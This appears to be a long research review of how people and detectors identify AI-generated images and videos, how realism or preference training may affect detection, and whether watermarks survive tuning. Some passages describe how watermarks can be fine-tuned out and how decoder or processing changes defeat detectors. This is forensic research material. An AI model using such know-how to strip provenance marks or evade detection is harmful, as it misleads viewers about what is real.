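In the largest experiment on generated images, run in 2024, people recognised about three quarters of the fakes. In some tests of newer generators, people do little better than chance. Someone can also make fakes more convincing without training anything, by generating many images and keeping the best, which lowered viewers' accuracy by roughly 15 percentage points in the 2024 experiment. The effect of preference training is much less clear, because hardly any of these studies compare a generator before and after it.

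### Accuracy and the habit of answering "real"

The simplest test shows people one item at a time and asks whether it is real or generated. Accuracy on fakes alone depends partly on how suspicious the viewers are. Someone who calls everything fake gets every fake right without being able to tell fakes from real items. If fakes look exactly like real items, viewers call real items fake as often as they call fakes fake.

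The dataset of real and generated videos in *DF26* (2026) includes clips from LTX 2.3, which can turn a still image into a video. Viewers called 25.2% of the clips from one version of this generator fake, but they also called 24.0% of the real clips fake, so the generated clips were about as convincing as real ones. The comparison is well matched because the generator started from the first frames of those same real videos.

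Many viewers tend to guess "real" when they are unsure. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), people correctly identified 79% of real videos and 72% of fakes, and they were equally confident about both.

Researchers can reduce the effect of this habit by showing a fake beside a real item and asking which is which. The share of correct answers is the viewer's AUC. Pairs are easier than single items. Under a standard bell-curve model of perception, an unbiased viewer who judges 75% of single items correctly would judge 83% of pairs correctly. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026), a study of generated faces, gives each participant both tasks in random order.

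The wording of the question matters too. In *SynthForensics* (2026), 118 people compared pairs of videos and said which had better quality, which looked more realistic and which could be a fake. They could also answer that the two were equally realistic, or that both or neither could be fake. When a generated clip appeared beside real footage, viewers judged it more realistic only 23.8% of the time, but they identified it as a fake only 40.2% of the time. People may therefore find a fake less realistic than real footage without concluding that it is fake.

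### Scene, flaws and viewing time

In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025) invited visitors to a public website to judge images one at a time. Over the whole project, they collected 749,828 responses from 50,444 people on 1,083 images. The main phase, with 539,749 of these responses from 37,568 people, used 149 real photographs and 450 images from Midjourney, Adobe Firefly and Stable Diffusion. The team chose the 450 from more than 3,000 generated images, keeping ones that did not look fake at first glance.

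Participants correctly identified 76% of the generated images and 74% of the photographs. These figures leave out 68 generated images and four photographs that more than 90% of viewers got right, so accuracy on the full set was higher. Of the people who judged at least ten images, 34% got nine or more of their first ten right. About 1% would have done so if everyone had guessed.

A test about fakes can also make people more suspicious. Participants called 63% of images fake at the start, although this bias shrank after a few images. In a study of preferences, Mannering and colleagues avoided the problem by waiting until the end to tell participants that half the images were real photographs.

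Accuracy differed only modestly between types of scene:

| Scene | Accuracy on generated images | Accuracy on photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Portrait | 72.7% | 71.1% |
| One person, full body | 77.2% | 75.5% |
| Posed group | 76.2% | 76.7% |
| Candid group | 73.4% | 74.8% |

Kamali and colleagues say that accuracy rises with scene complexity, but generated candid groups, the most complex type, were almost as hard to spot as generated portraits. Portraits still account for more of the most convincing fakes. About 16% of generated portraits were among the tenth of images that fooled people most, compared with 3% of posed groups. Portraits often have blurred backgrounds and simple poses, which leave few places for mistakes. Photographers also retouch many real portraits, which can make them look artificial.

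The team then labelled the visible flaws in 218 generated images that participants identified correctly less than 80% of the time. Separately, they used GPT-3.5 to sort 34,675 comments in which participants explained why an image looked generated.

| Type of flaw | Example | Labelled images with the flaw | Comments mentioning it | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | Slack guitar strings | 58.7% | 21% | 64.1% |
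| Anatomical | Extra fingers | 51.4% | 61% | 65.0% |
| Stylistic | Waxy skin | 39.0% | 30% | 64.9% |

Average accuracy was nearly the same for all three, but participants mentioned functional flaws much less often than the team found them. This comparison is rough because the comments were not limited to the 218 labelled images. Still, if raters also overlook functional flaws when they choose between images, training on their choices will correct hands and skin sooner than guitar strings.

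Viewing time had a clearer effect. After each participant's first five images, the website randomly varied how long each image stayed on screen. Accuracy on generated images was 72% after one second, 77% after five, 80% after ten and 82% after twenty. Accuracy on photographs levelled off at about 77% after five seconds. One second was evidently enough for people to learn a lot from an image's overall look. Functional flaws took longer to find. Accuracy on images with these flaws rose by 18 points between one second and unlimited time, compared with 11 points for images with anatomical or stylistic flaws. People who rate images quickly may therefore reward images with flaws they would notice if they looked for longer.

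### How much human selection adds

To measure the effect of their own selection, Kamali and colleagues reused the prompts for 39 of the generated images, making at least 11 new images from each prompt, 482 in total. They showed all the new images, good or bad, to website visitors. The table gives the average difference in accuracy between the new images and the selected ones.

| Accuracy on the selected image | Extra accuracy on unselected images |
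|---|---|
| 30–50% | 31 points |
| 50–60% | 23 points |
| 60–70% | 11 points |
| 70–80% | 8 points |
| Over 80% | 4 points |

The 31 points probably overstate the effect of the team's judgement. The top row contains the images that fooled the most people, so some of them were probably lucky results for their prompts. New images from those prompts would tend to be easier to recognise even if the team had chosen them at random. In the bottom row, random choice would tend to make the new images harder to recognise, but they were still 4 points easier, so selection seems to have had an effect. That effect averaged 7.8 points for Midjourney, 16.9 for Stable Diffusion and 19.0 for Firefly, or about 15 weighting the three equally.

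A rough calculation shows how strong this selection was. The most convincing of $n$ images should beat a fraction $n/(n+1)$ of new images from the same prompt. The team's choices beat 408 of the 482 new images, or about 85%, which corresponds to picking the most convincing of five or six. They also beat every new image for 18 of the 39 prompts, which, with about 12 new images per prompt, corresponds to picking the most convincing of ten or eleven. Both estimates are noisy, but they fit the team's account of keeping about one image in seven.

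In theory, perfect tuning has the same effect as generating many images and filtering them by reward, so this experiment gives a rough idea of what tuning on human judgements of realism could achieve. Training could select more strongly than picking one image in seven. Kamali and colleagues call human curation a bottleneck to making fake images at scale, and successful realism training could partly remove it, because nobody would have to sort the images once training was finished.

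The experiment is weaker evidence about a preference reward, because the team kept images that looked real rather than images they liked. Selection also can't remove a flaw that every candidate shares. This may explain the small gain for Midjourney, whose images often had stylistic artefacts that the team found hard to eliminate. All three generators were finished products, so some may already have had preference training.

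Choosing images by eye should leave invisible traces largely intact, because the generator and its decoder don't change. The team measured only human accuracy, but it released its images, so other researchers could run forensic detectors on both the selected and unselected images. If the detectors did equally well on both sets while people did worse on the selected one, that would support the theory that human approval mainly removes visible evidence.

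### Public quizzes and newer generators

Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues (2025), in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, analysed Microsoft's "Real or Not" quiz. Over eight days in August 2024, about 12,500 people made roughly 287,000 judgements and were right 62% of the time. The images came from several generators, including DALL-E 3, Midjourney v6 and Stable Diffusion 3, and the team did not pick only the most deceptive ones.

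About two thirds of the images that players saw were generated, so someone who always answered "generated" would have scored about 67%, better than the players did. The published totals imply that players recognised 63% of generated images and about 60% of photographs, so they could tell the two apart, but not well. They may have scored below the 75% in Kamali and colleagues' experiment partly because of what the pictures showed. Players did best on pictures of people, which Kamali's team used throughout, and worst on natural and urban landscapes.

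Roca and colleagues also report that a detector their team was developing correctly identified more than 95% of both real and generated images.

Results for newer generators are closer to chance. Das reports in *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, published by the research group Epoch AI, that US adults identify about 71% of images from early Midjourney models but only 54% of those from models released since 2025. The AI institute Mila reports in *Unmasking deepfakes with AI* that people in its study caught fakes from modern models about half the time. Both figures cover only fakes, so how well people can tell fakes from photographs also depends on how often they would call photographs fake.

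In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 people averaged 54% accuracy across real and generated images, and they improved little over repeated attempts. But the test used 120 deliberately difficult images, with carefully curated fakes from Midjourney. Curation alone could explain a good part of the gap between 54% and the results of broader tests.

The decline from 71% to 54% in Epoch AI's figures can't be attributed to preference training either, because newer models also differ from older ones in size, architecture and training data. To isolate the effect of preference training, researchers would have to show people images from the same generator before and after it, along with real photographs. The Tencent experiment with FLUX.1-dev compared images from before and after the training, but its annotators graded realism and did not try to spot fakes.

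Pooling the existing studies would not solve this problem. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, found that the studies differed too much in design, participants and type of media to combine. Among studies without a clear conclusion about people's uncertainty, accuracy ranged from 54% to 78%. A meta-analysis cited in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) combined results from 56 papers, but it appeared in 2024, before the newest generators.

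### Faces that look more real than photographs

*Is this real?*, a study of how people and machines handle deepfakes, summarises earlier research on generated faces. Nightingale and Farid (2022) found that people were no better than chance at recognising generated faces and rated them as more trustworthy than real ones. Miller and colleagues (2023) found that people judged generated faces to be real more often than they did real faces, an effect they called "AI hyperrealism".

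Better imitation alone can't explain why viewers call generated faces real more often than they do real faces. If the two looked exactly alike, viewers would call them real equally often, so there must be a visible difference that viewers misread. Someone who picks out the fake in only 40% of pairs would be right 60% of the time by reversing every answer.

Yildirim (2026), in *Scientists Think This Is the Best Way to Detect AI Slop Imagery*, reports that participants in an Australian National University study rated generated faces as more symmetrical, well-proportioned and attractive than real ones, but less distinctive, memorable and expressive. The researchers attribute this to generators producing faces close to the average of those in their training data.

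They then trained 45 people in six blocks of 96 tasks. In each task, participants learned whether a face was real and rated it on a quality such as symmetry. Their average accuracy at spotting generated faces nearly doubled, and the best participants were almost perfect. Average accuracy can nearly double only if it starts at about 50% or lower, so the faces were very deceptive before the training. But they still contained cues that people could learn.

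Generators don't need preference training to produce such faces. People in Microsoft's quiz recognised fewer than half of the faces from GANs, which learn from a software discriminator, not from human choices. But preference training could strengthen the effect. Mannering and colleagues' pair of faces showed that popular reward models can score an attractive face above a more realistic one. A generator tuned on such scores might become more convincing to people who associate symmetry with real faces and easier to recognise for people who have learned otherwise. Nobody seems to have tested this.

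A generator can win 50% of its comparisons against photographs and still make fakes that people can detect. For example, half of its portraits might beat every photograph because they look flawless, while the other half lose because of mangled hands. A viewer who knew both signs could spot nearly every fake. RealGen's 50.2% win rate in GPT-5's comparisons therefore does not prove that its images are indistinguishable from photographs.

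### The look of phone photographs

Many people treat polish as a sign of AI, and they sometimes mistake real photographs for generated ones as a result. In Microsoft's quiz, the three images that people misjudged most often were all real photographs with unusual light or colour. Players were right only 12.6% of the time about a photograph of US troops in Afghanistan, in which a fast shutter had frozen a helicopter's blades. Roca and colleagues suggest that people had come to associate generated images with an over-refined studio look.

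In late 2025, some commercial products began to lose that look. Johnson reported in The Verge article *Google’s AI model is getting really good at spoofing phone photos* that Google's Nano Banana Pro often made images with the flat exposure, strong sharpening and visible noise of phone photographs. In *Spot the fake* (2025), an Android Authority quiz for readers, the casual selfie was generated and the polished portrait was real. PetaPixel's *Google’s Nano Banana Pro AI Model Further Erodes Trust in Photos* quotes the content creator Jeremy Carrasco as saying that much of the old gloss and smoothness had been "straightened out".

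Other companies let users reduce the stylised look. Johnson's second article, *AI image generators are getting better by getting worse*, describes controls for this in Adobe's and Meta's generators. It also describes viral AI-generated clips that imitate grainy security camera footage. Ben Sandofsky, a co-founder of the camera app Halide, told Johnson that Google may have avoided the "uncanny valley", where something almost lifelike seems disturbing, by copying the familiar processing of phone cameras. Phone cameras already make scenes look slightly unnatural, so generated images that imitate phone photos can look that way too and still be believable.

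In 2026, Digital Trends' *AI image generators have escaped nightmare fingers* found that new image generators from Meta, Google and OpenAI still made images that looked like product advertisements. TechRadar's *Now almost every image looks flat or cartoonish* reports that some users complained about the look of images from Google's later Nano Banana 2. It suggests that the text model that interprets prompts may have changed while the image generator stayed the same.

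It is not publicly known whether preference training caused the shift to phone-like images. A Google spokesperson told Johnson that the company had not specifically steered Nano Banana Pro towards the look and had not used Google Photos for it. The look could still be a side effect of preference training if raters happened to favour natural-looking pictures. But in most of the experiments on general preference rewards, images became more polished, so a reward aimed at realism is a more likely cause than a general one.

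Training on human approval may not be the main reason fakes are hard to detect. A developer could get a similar result by including more ordinary snapshots in the initial training data or by rewriting users' prompts. Roca and colleagues made images that look like amateur photographs with an earlier generator, Flux, just by asking for that style. Google could narrow down the cause by giving the same prompts to versions of its model saved before and after each stage of tuning, with prompt rewriting turned off, and asking people to distinguish the results from real phone photographs.

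## Detector benchmarks across generations of image models

Detectors built for older image generators often miss most images from new ones, but retrained detectors still find traces of generation in the new images. No benchmark shows that preference training caused these misses. Newer generators also differ from older ones in architecture, training data and decoder, and changing the decoder alone can make a detector much less accurate.

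### One detector for many generators

In 2019, a detector trained on one generator could recognise images from most others. In *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now* (2019), Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained a standard image classifier on 720,000 images, half photographs and half from an early GAN called ProGAN. They randomly blurred and compressed some training images, which usually helped the classifier recognise images from other generators.

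The team tested the detector on 11 image generators, including ProGAN, and measured average precision, which, like AUC, scores how well a detector ranks fakes above photographs. Guessing scores 50% when there are equal numbers of each. One version of the detector averaged 92.6%. It also scored 99.1% on StyleGAN2, which came out after the team first wrote the paper.

For most generators, the fakes that the detector scored as most likely to be generated did not look noticeably worse than the rest, so Wang and colleagues concluded that it probably relied on low-level artefacts. If so, making images look better would not necessarily defeat it.

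The team put "for now" in the title as a warning that fakes could suddenly become indistinguishable from photographs if GAN training ever reached its theoretical end point. They also expected the resizing and compression that social media sites apply to make detection harder.

### Old detectors and new generators

The 2019 detector eventually failed because diffusion and flow models replaced GANs, not because GANs reached that end point. In *AIGI-26*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested it on fakes from 26 generators from 2025 and 2026 and an equal number of real images on similar subjects. It caught only 9.4% of the fakes. A different threshold would not have helped much, because its average precision was 59.2%.

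The team then retrained the same network on 12,660 images from the benchmark, and it caught 86.6% of the fakes in the rest. More recent detectors followed a similar pattern:

| Detector | Fakes caught, as released | Accuracy, as released | Fakes caught, retrained | Accuracy, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (2019) | 9.4% | 52.8% | 86.6% | 84.8% |
| AIDE (2025) | 0.1% | 49.7% | 88.2% | 87.1% |
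| Effort (2025) | 9.3% | 47.6% | 75.3% | 70.3% |
| LTD (2026) | 3.7% | 50.0% | 97.8% | 87.1% |

The team's new detector design had the highest accuracy after training, 88.5%. By Garland's rule, the total variation distance between the real and generated images in this benchmark is at least 0.77.

The test favoured the retrained detectors, because they had seen examples from all 26 generators. The real images came from a web collection, and although Ding and colleagues saved every image again in the same format, this doesn't erase earlier compression or resizing. A retrained detector could have learned partly to recognise traces of that earlier processing.

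A deployed detector has to face generators that did not exist when its developers trained it. For this reason, *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors* (2025) recommends training on older generators and testing on newer ones in order of release. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) compares a new detector, FOX, with four earlier methods trained on the same data. It gives average AUCs for all 33 test generators, for the 21 released after June 2024 and for the 14 released after December 2024. Subtracting one group from another gives the average for each period:

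| Detector | 12 oldest generators | 7 from the second half of 2024 | 14 newest generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPAI | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| RINE | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| B-Free | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| DINO-MAC | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| FOX | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.93 |

Four of the five detectors did worst on the newest generators, but the declines are modest and SPAI shows none. The near-total failures in AIGI-26 therefore depend heavily on how the developers trained each detector.

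Detection rates have also fallen for images in circulation. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) tested three detectors and three vision-language models on 10,866 generated images that users of the social network X had discussed in Community Notes, which add context to posts. The share of fakes that each of the six systems caught fell from 2023 to 2025, while false positive rates stayed fairly stable. The sample leaves out fakes that nobody noticed, so it can't show how well the systems detect the most convincing ones.

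### Generator identity and visual quality in REALIS

If a benchmark's real and generated images show different subjects, a detector can score well by recognising the subject. *REALIS*, released in September 2026, reduces this problem by starting from real images. One model describes each image, another turns the description into a prompt, and three or four generators receive the same prompt. *REALIS* then applies the same limits on brightness, complexity and other characteristics to real and generated images. The dataset has 1.43 million images, with fakes from 42 generators.

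The developers also built a difficult subset called Expert. They compared each image with its nearest neighbours in a 12-dimensional summary of content and visual characteristics, and kept it only if images like it were about equally common among real and generated ones, within a factor of about 1.65. Then they kept only the hardest generators. Finally, a vision-language model scored each generated image from 1 to 10 on how well it matched the prompt, whether it made sense, its technical quality and the complexity of the scene, and they kept only images that scored at least 8 on all four.

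| Images tested | Mean AUC of pretrained detectors |
|---|---|
| Training split, mostly older generators | 0.871 |
| Whole pool before the selection | 0.826 |
| Similar real and generated images | 0.809 |
| The same, from the hardest generators only | 0.723 |
| The same, with high quality scores | 0.716 |

Restricting the generators lowered the AUC by 0.086, while removing images with lower quality scores lowered it by only 0.007. If these detectors relied mainly on flaws that the quality judge penalises, removing those images should have lowered the AUC more. An image's generator seems to affect detection much more than its quality score does.

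This is weaker evidence about human approval, because the judge was a model and none of its four scores measured whether an image could pass for a photograph. Krea found that general-purpose vision-language models often overlook malformed limbs, so some visible flaws probably survived. The final filter also had fewer bad images to remove, because the developers had already removed images that scored below 6.5 and the generators remaining at the last step were mostly good.

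*REALIS* is also unclear about how the developers chose the generators, calling them "hardest" in one place and "strongest" in another. If the developers chose them because detectors did badly on them, a large drop was guaranteed, but if they chose them for quality, part of the drop could be an effect of quality. The averages also can't come from the typical off-the-shelf detectors in the paper's main results, because most of those scored below 0.7 even on the easier validation images.

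A separate comparison that doesn't depend on the order of these steps also supports the importance of the generator. Average AUC differed by about 0.31 between the easiest and hardest of the seven open generators in Expert, but by only 0.05 between types of content.

### Are newer or better-liked models harder to detect?

A generator's release date is a poor guide to how hard its images are to detect. REALIS trained 14 detectors on its own data and tested them on each generator. The detectors averaged an AUC of 0.859 on the ordinary test split, although six of that split's ten generators came out in 2025. On the Expert set, they averaged 0.754 on the open generators, which date from 2024 and 2025, and 0.744 on the closed ones, most of which date from 2026. AUC on the closed generators ranged from 0.83 for Imagen 4 Ultra to 0.66 for Recraft V4.

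Detectors performed about as well on images from generators that were absent from their training data. On the test split, average AUC was 0.865 for generators the detectors had trained on and 0.853 for the others. On the validation split, detectors did slightly better on the generators they had not trained on.

To measure how well liked each open generator might be, the team compared its images with other generators' images for the same prompts, using three preference models. The average share of wins rose from 43% for generators in the training split to 68% for the open generators in Expert, so the better-liked group was harder to detect. Within Expert, the relationship was much less tidy:

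| Generator | Release year | Average share of wins | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large-Turbo | 2024 | 54% | 0.93 |
| HiDream-I1-Full | 2025 | 81% | 0.83 |
| Kandinsky 5 | 2025 | 68% | 0.61 |

HiDream had the most wins of any open generator under every preference model, yet detectors did far better on its images than on Kandinsky's. If preference-model wins determined how hard images were to detect, HiDream's should have been the hardest among the open generators. However, these wins don't measure how strongly a developer trained on preferences.

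AUC understates the practical problem with the Expert images. At the default threshold, the retrained detectors caught an average of 69% of fakes in the test split but only 45% in Expert, while the false positive rate stayed at 16%. One detector had an AUC of about 0.92 on images from SRPO, the realism-tuned version of FLUX.1-dev, but caught only 35% of them.

### Processing and false alarms

Ordinary file handling can damage detection more than a change of generator. The REALIS team applied 35 kinds of processing, including blur, cropping, noise, colour changes, repeated compression and invisible watermarks. They put each image through a random chain of up to five main operations, then made further changes, such as shrinking, to most of the images.

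Processing the images lowered the average AUC on the open generators in Expert from 0.79 to 0.60. On the processed images, the best off-the-shelf conventional detector reached 0.550, the best detector trained on REALIS reached 0.752, and Gemma 4 31B, a general vision-language model with no special training, reached 0.622. The AUC gap between the easiest and hardest generators to detect also narrowed, from 0.31 to 0.16, because AUC fell most for the generators that had been easiest to detect.

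*REALIS* attributes much of the loss to false alarms on real images. Repeated JPEG compression, though, mostly made conventional detectors miss more fakes, while neural compression mostly made them flag more real images. Neural compression encodes a picture with one network and rebuilds it with another that works much like an image generator's decoder, so it may leave similar traces in real photographs. The vision-language models flagged more real images and missed fewer fakes after every type of processing, so judging them by catch rate alone would make it seem that processing had improved them.

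A competition the same year shows how much effort robust detection can take. *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest that used 42 image generators and 36 types of image processing. It drew 511 registered participants, and 20 teams submitted valid final entries. The organisers supplied training images from 20 open generators and reserved most of the strongest generators for the later stages.

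Some entrants collected their own images from newer generators. The teams MICV and Ant International both added images from Qwen-Image, which the organisers had reserved, and MICV also bought access to commercial generators. The contest therefore measured both how well teams kept their training data up to date and how well their detectors handled unknown generators. Ant International's entry combined two networks with 14 billion parameters in total and processed about two images a second on a data-centre processor, which would be expensive for a site with millions of uploads a day.

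### The trace of the decoder

Traces from the decoder are the most likely to survive preference training. Pandey (2026), in *Déjà VAE*, measured them using an autoencoder, which is an encoder combined with its decoder. A generated image has already come out of a decoder, so passing it through the same autoencoder should barely change it, while a photograph should change more.

Write $R(v)$ for the rebuilt copy of image $v$, and $\phi(v)$ for the list of numbers that a general vision model produces partway through processing it. The score is

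$$s(v) = -\log\big(1-\cos(\phi(v),\phi(R(v)))\big)$$

The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, so a high score means the image hardly changed and is more likely to be generated. The test needs no training on fakes, but it requires exactly the right decoder. The table shows the share of fakes caught at a false positive rate of 5%.

| Generator | Its own decoder | A near-identical version |
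|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.3 | 99.5% | 21.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 99.0% | 26.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 95.0% | 16.0% |
| SDXL | 100% | 7.0% |

The SDXL result needs some caution, because Pandey found the matching version only after the one chosen in advance had failed. But the pattern holds across all four. A developer could unintentionally defeat this test with a small decoder update that doesn't change how the pictures look.

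If tuning does not change the decoder, one such test should work on a base model and all its tuned versions. Pandey did not compare generators before and after preference training, so this remains a prediction. The test also requires access to the decoder, which companies with closed generators rarely provide.

The trace is also fragile. Pandey trained detectors on photographs and their rebuilt copies, with no generated images. On unprocessed images from an older benchmark, one of them caught 87.5% of fakes, slightly more than a detector trained on 162,000 generated images. When the images were shrunk and recompressed, or mildly blurred, the share of fakes that Pandey's detectors caught fell by 19 to 27 percentage points. It fell by at most 8 points for the detector trained on generated images, which relies more on content. With the threshold unchanged, compression also raised the share of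 photographs that Pandey's detectors wrongly flagged as fake from about 5% to between 15% and 19%.

The study also shows how a benchmark can mislead. In Chameleon, a popular collection of web images, every real image is 500 pixels wide, but only one of the 11,170 fakes is, so a rule that checks the width would classify almost every image correctly. On another benchmark, Pandey's detector beat its rival by 4.4 points with photographs shrunk to match the fakes' size but lost by 9.7 points with cropped ones. Choices like these could easily create or hide a decline of a few points between generations of image models.

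### Separating preference training from other changes

As with the studies of human viewers, a drop in detection from older to newer generators can't show which of their many differences caused it.

The clearest evidence for a specific cause concerns the decoder. In *Stay-Positive*, Rajan and Lee (2025) studied a detector trained on photographs and images from an early diffusion model. Its average precision was 99.97% on Stable Diffusion images but 57.25% on FLUX.1-dev images, where random ranking would give about 33%.

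To find out why, the researchers passed 3,000 photographs through the autoencoders of both the early diffusion model and FLUX. The copies showed the same scenes, and neither prompts nor preference training affected them. The FLUX copies still had more of the features that the detector associated with real photographs, and fewer of those it associated with fakes. The older autoencoder loses fine details such as small text, so the detector had probably learned to treat fine detail as a sign of a real photograph, and FLUX's autoencoder preserves more of that detail.

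Rajan and Lee then retrained only the detector's last layer, on its original data, and allowed features to count only as evidence that an image was fake. Average precision on FLUX images rose to 99.33%, although the detector had never trained on a FLUX image. The images had already contained detectable traces, but misleading evidence of realism had outweighed them in the detector's output.

A generator's architecture also matters. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Ghosts Beneath Textures*, combined 5,000 images from each of 14 generators so that the subjects largely cancelled out, leaving faint texture patterns that were strongly associated with the generators' architectures. In *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift*, five detectors were trained on art from older diffusion models and tested on a model with a newer architecture, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They misclassified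 many of its images as human work, though they still rarely flagged real human art as AI-generated.

The decoder can't fully explain why some models' images are harder to detect. Kandinsky 5 and Z-Image-Turbo use the same autoencoder as FLUX.1-dev, but the detectors in *REALIS* were worse at recognising images from either model than images from FLUX.1-dev. Z-Image's tuning for photorealism could have contributed, but the model also differs from FLUX.1-dev in architecture and training data.

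REALIS could support a better test because it includes FLUX.1-dev and two generators derived from the same family, SRPO and FLUX.1 Krea. However, FLUX.1-dev is in the ordinary test split, while the other two are in the Expert split, where the developers deliberately kept difficult images. A fair comparison would give all three generators the same prompts, keep every image and retrain the detectors on each generator in turn. Until someone does this, RealBench's comparison of rewards on FLUX.1-dev is better evidence about preference training than any trend across release years. In that comparison, general preference training did not help images escape detection.

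## Watermarks and provenance marks under optimisation

Preference training probably doesn't weaken most image watermarks, because the mark is usually added at a stage the training doesn't change. The main exception is a mark embedded in the denoising network, which DPO and GRPO do change. Both conclusions are inferences from how the systems work. Nobody seems to have published a test of an image watermark before and after preference training.

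Because developers add a watermark on purpose, a picture can look perfectly real and still carry one.

### Where the mark enters

A reward can train a generator to leave out a watermark or provenance mark only if the scored images contain the mark, the reward depends on the mark's strength, and training can alter whatever produces it. Training can also accidentally damage a mark by changing the weights that encode it.

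**Marks added after generation.** Google's SynthID and Meta's Pixel Seal use one network to add a faint pattern to the finished image and another to read it. During tuning, the reward model normally scores the image before this step, so the mark doesn't affect the reward. The marking network doesn't change either, but it receives different pictures, some of which may be harder to mark. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) lists nearly uniform images and slow gradients among the difficult cases. A generator that learned to make smoother pictures might therefore leave slightly less room for a mark.

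If a developer scored the images after watermarking them, the generator could in principle learn to cancel part of the watermark. Human raters wouldn't encourage this, since they can't see a good watermark, but the watermark might affect the score from a reward model, which is computed from the pixels.

**Marks in the decoder.** *The Stable Signature* (2023) describes a method from Meta that fine-tunes the decoder so that every image it produces contains a 48-bit message. *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models* (2026) presents another method that builds the mark into the decoder. With these methods, the reward is computed on marked images, but tuning usually doesn't change the decoder, which adds its message to whatever the tuned network outputs.

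The tuned network can still produce more images on which the mark is weak. Stable Signature puts its signal in textured areas, and its message is harder to read from very uniform images. Suppose the software fails to read the mark in 1% of the base model's images, and the reward gives only those images one extra point for smoothness. With $\beta=0.5$, perfect tuning multiplies their odds by 7.4, so the failure rate rises to about 7%.

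Even perfect tuning can only reweight the images the base model can already make. If all of those images have a readable mark, every image from the tuned model has one too. This holds even when the reward comes from a perfect discriminator, which would classify any marked image as fake.

The protection disappears if the developer also trains the decoder. A preference reward does little to encourage removal of an invisible pattern, but it does not preserve the pattern either. If a detector has learned to recognise the mark, using it as the reward strongly encourages removal. Developers can avoid both problems by tuning first and then marking the decoder, which takes only a short fine-tuning run.

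*WARP* (Abud, Yakushev and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of image watermarks, describes two methods that put a mark in the generator's starting noise. Tree-Ring places a structured pattern in the noise's frequencies. Gaussian Shading encodes bits in the noise while preserving its overall distribution. Software reads such a mark by running the generator in reverse to estimate the noise behind a picture.

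A developer can use unmarked starting noise during preference training, so that the reward is never computed on watermarked pictures. The operator also chooses the noise at release, so training can't make marked noise rarer. But training does change how the model turns noise into a picture, so software that still reverses the base model may recover the wrong noise. Even with the new weights, the right noise would be hard to recover if tuning had made many different noises lead to almost the same picture.

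**Marks in the denoising network.** *GaussMarker* (2025) describes AquaLoRA, which fine-tunes the denoising network to carry the mark. *AngelFingerprint* (2026) puts a mark for image editing in a small set of weights added to the same network. Preference training adjusts this network, so these marks are the most exposed to it.

The choice is hardest for open models. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Signature is Unstable*, point out that people who run an open model can skip a marking step or use unmarked noise. Only a mark in the weights stays in place by default, and further training can erase it.

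### Tests of marks under further training

The closest test used a language model. *SAME* (2026) enables a model to process prompts in a private vocabulary, which its owner can later use to show that the model is theirs. The team inserted this mark, trained the model with DPO on a safety dataset and tested the mark after every pass through the data. The model's performance on prompts in the private vocabulary stayed largely stable.

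This shows that a mark in a model's weights can survive preference training. But the mark identifies the model, not the texts it writes. The safety data probably contained nothing in the private vocabulary, so little in the training would have disturbed the mark. A mark that affects every output could be less likely to survive.

*Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025) found that watermarking often made models too cautious or too permissive. Generating two to four watermarked answers and keeping the best one restored the models' behaviour without affecting detection. This fits the theory, since every candidate was already marked. The result is some evidence that marks on outputs survive selection, but it doesn't test what happens when training changes the model's weights.

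Ordinary fine-tuning can erase marks. In *Intellectual Property Protection of Diffusion Models via the Watermark Diffusion Process* (2023), researchers fine-tuned all layers of a small image model that carried an ownership mark. The mark failed verification once the fine-tuning data exceeded about a fifth of the amount used to embed it. They suggest that the network lost the mark because the fine-tuning objective didn't include it.

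*MarkTune* (2025) reports a similar loss for text watermarks embedded in a language model's weights. For one version, trained in with GRPO, detection fell from about 95% of marked texts to 50% after 1,500 steps of further fine-tuning. For a version that produced better text, detection fell to 38%. Watermarks inserted with the paper's own method survived fine-tuning better, so durability depends on how the developer inserts the watermark.

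A preference reward doesn't measure the mark either, so similar forgetting is possible. If the developer marks the base model before tuning, the KL penalty should help, because it discourages changes in the output that don't raise the reward. Some other changes to a model seem not to harm the mark. In *Beyond Semantic Prompts* (2026), software still read more than 98% of an image mark's bits correctly after the team rounded the generator's weights to four-bit numbers.

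Deliberate removal is a harsher test. Stable Signature's developers tried to fine-tune the mark out of the decoder, and found it hard to damage the message much before artefacts appeared. Hu and colleagues later removed it from Stable Diffusion 2.1 with another form of fine-tuning that maintained image quality. *Robustness of Watermarking on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) also found that marks which resisted direct evasion were vulnerable to fine-tuning attacks. These attacks show that a mark in the weights can be removed, but not that approval training would remove it, because approval training doesn't target the mark.

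### When training does act on the mark

Souček, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel Seal*, trained one network to write a 256-bit message into an image and another to read it after the image was edited. They also trained a discriminator to tell marked images from the originals, and the writing network learned to fool it. This pressure to look natural is close to a realism reward for the watermark alone.

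Making a watermark easier to read conflicts with making it less visible. The table shows the result of changing the balance between these two goals. Bit accuracy is the share of the message that the watermark reader gets right after cropping, compression and a brightness change, and guessing gives 50%. A visibility of 1 means that 75% of observers would notice a difference from the original.

| Training | Bit accuracy | Visibility |
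|---|---|---|
| No discriminator | 97% | 0.96 |
| Pixel Seal | 94% | 0.44 |
| Discriminator sees an amplified mark | 86% | 0.30 |
| Heavy penalty on changes to pixels | 50% | Not measured |

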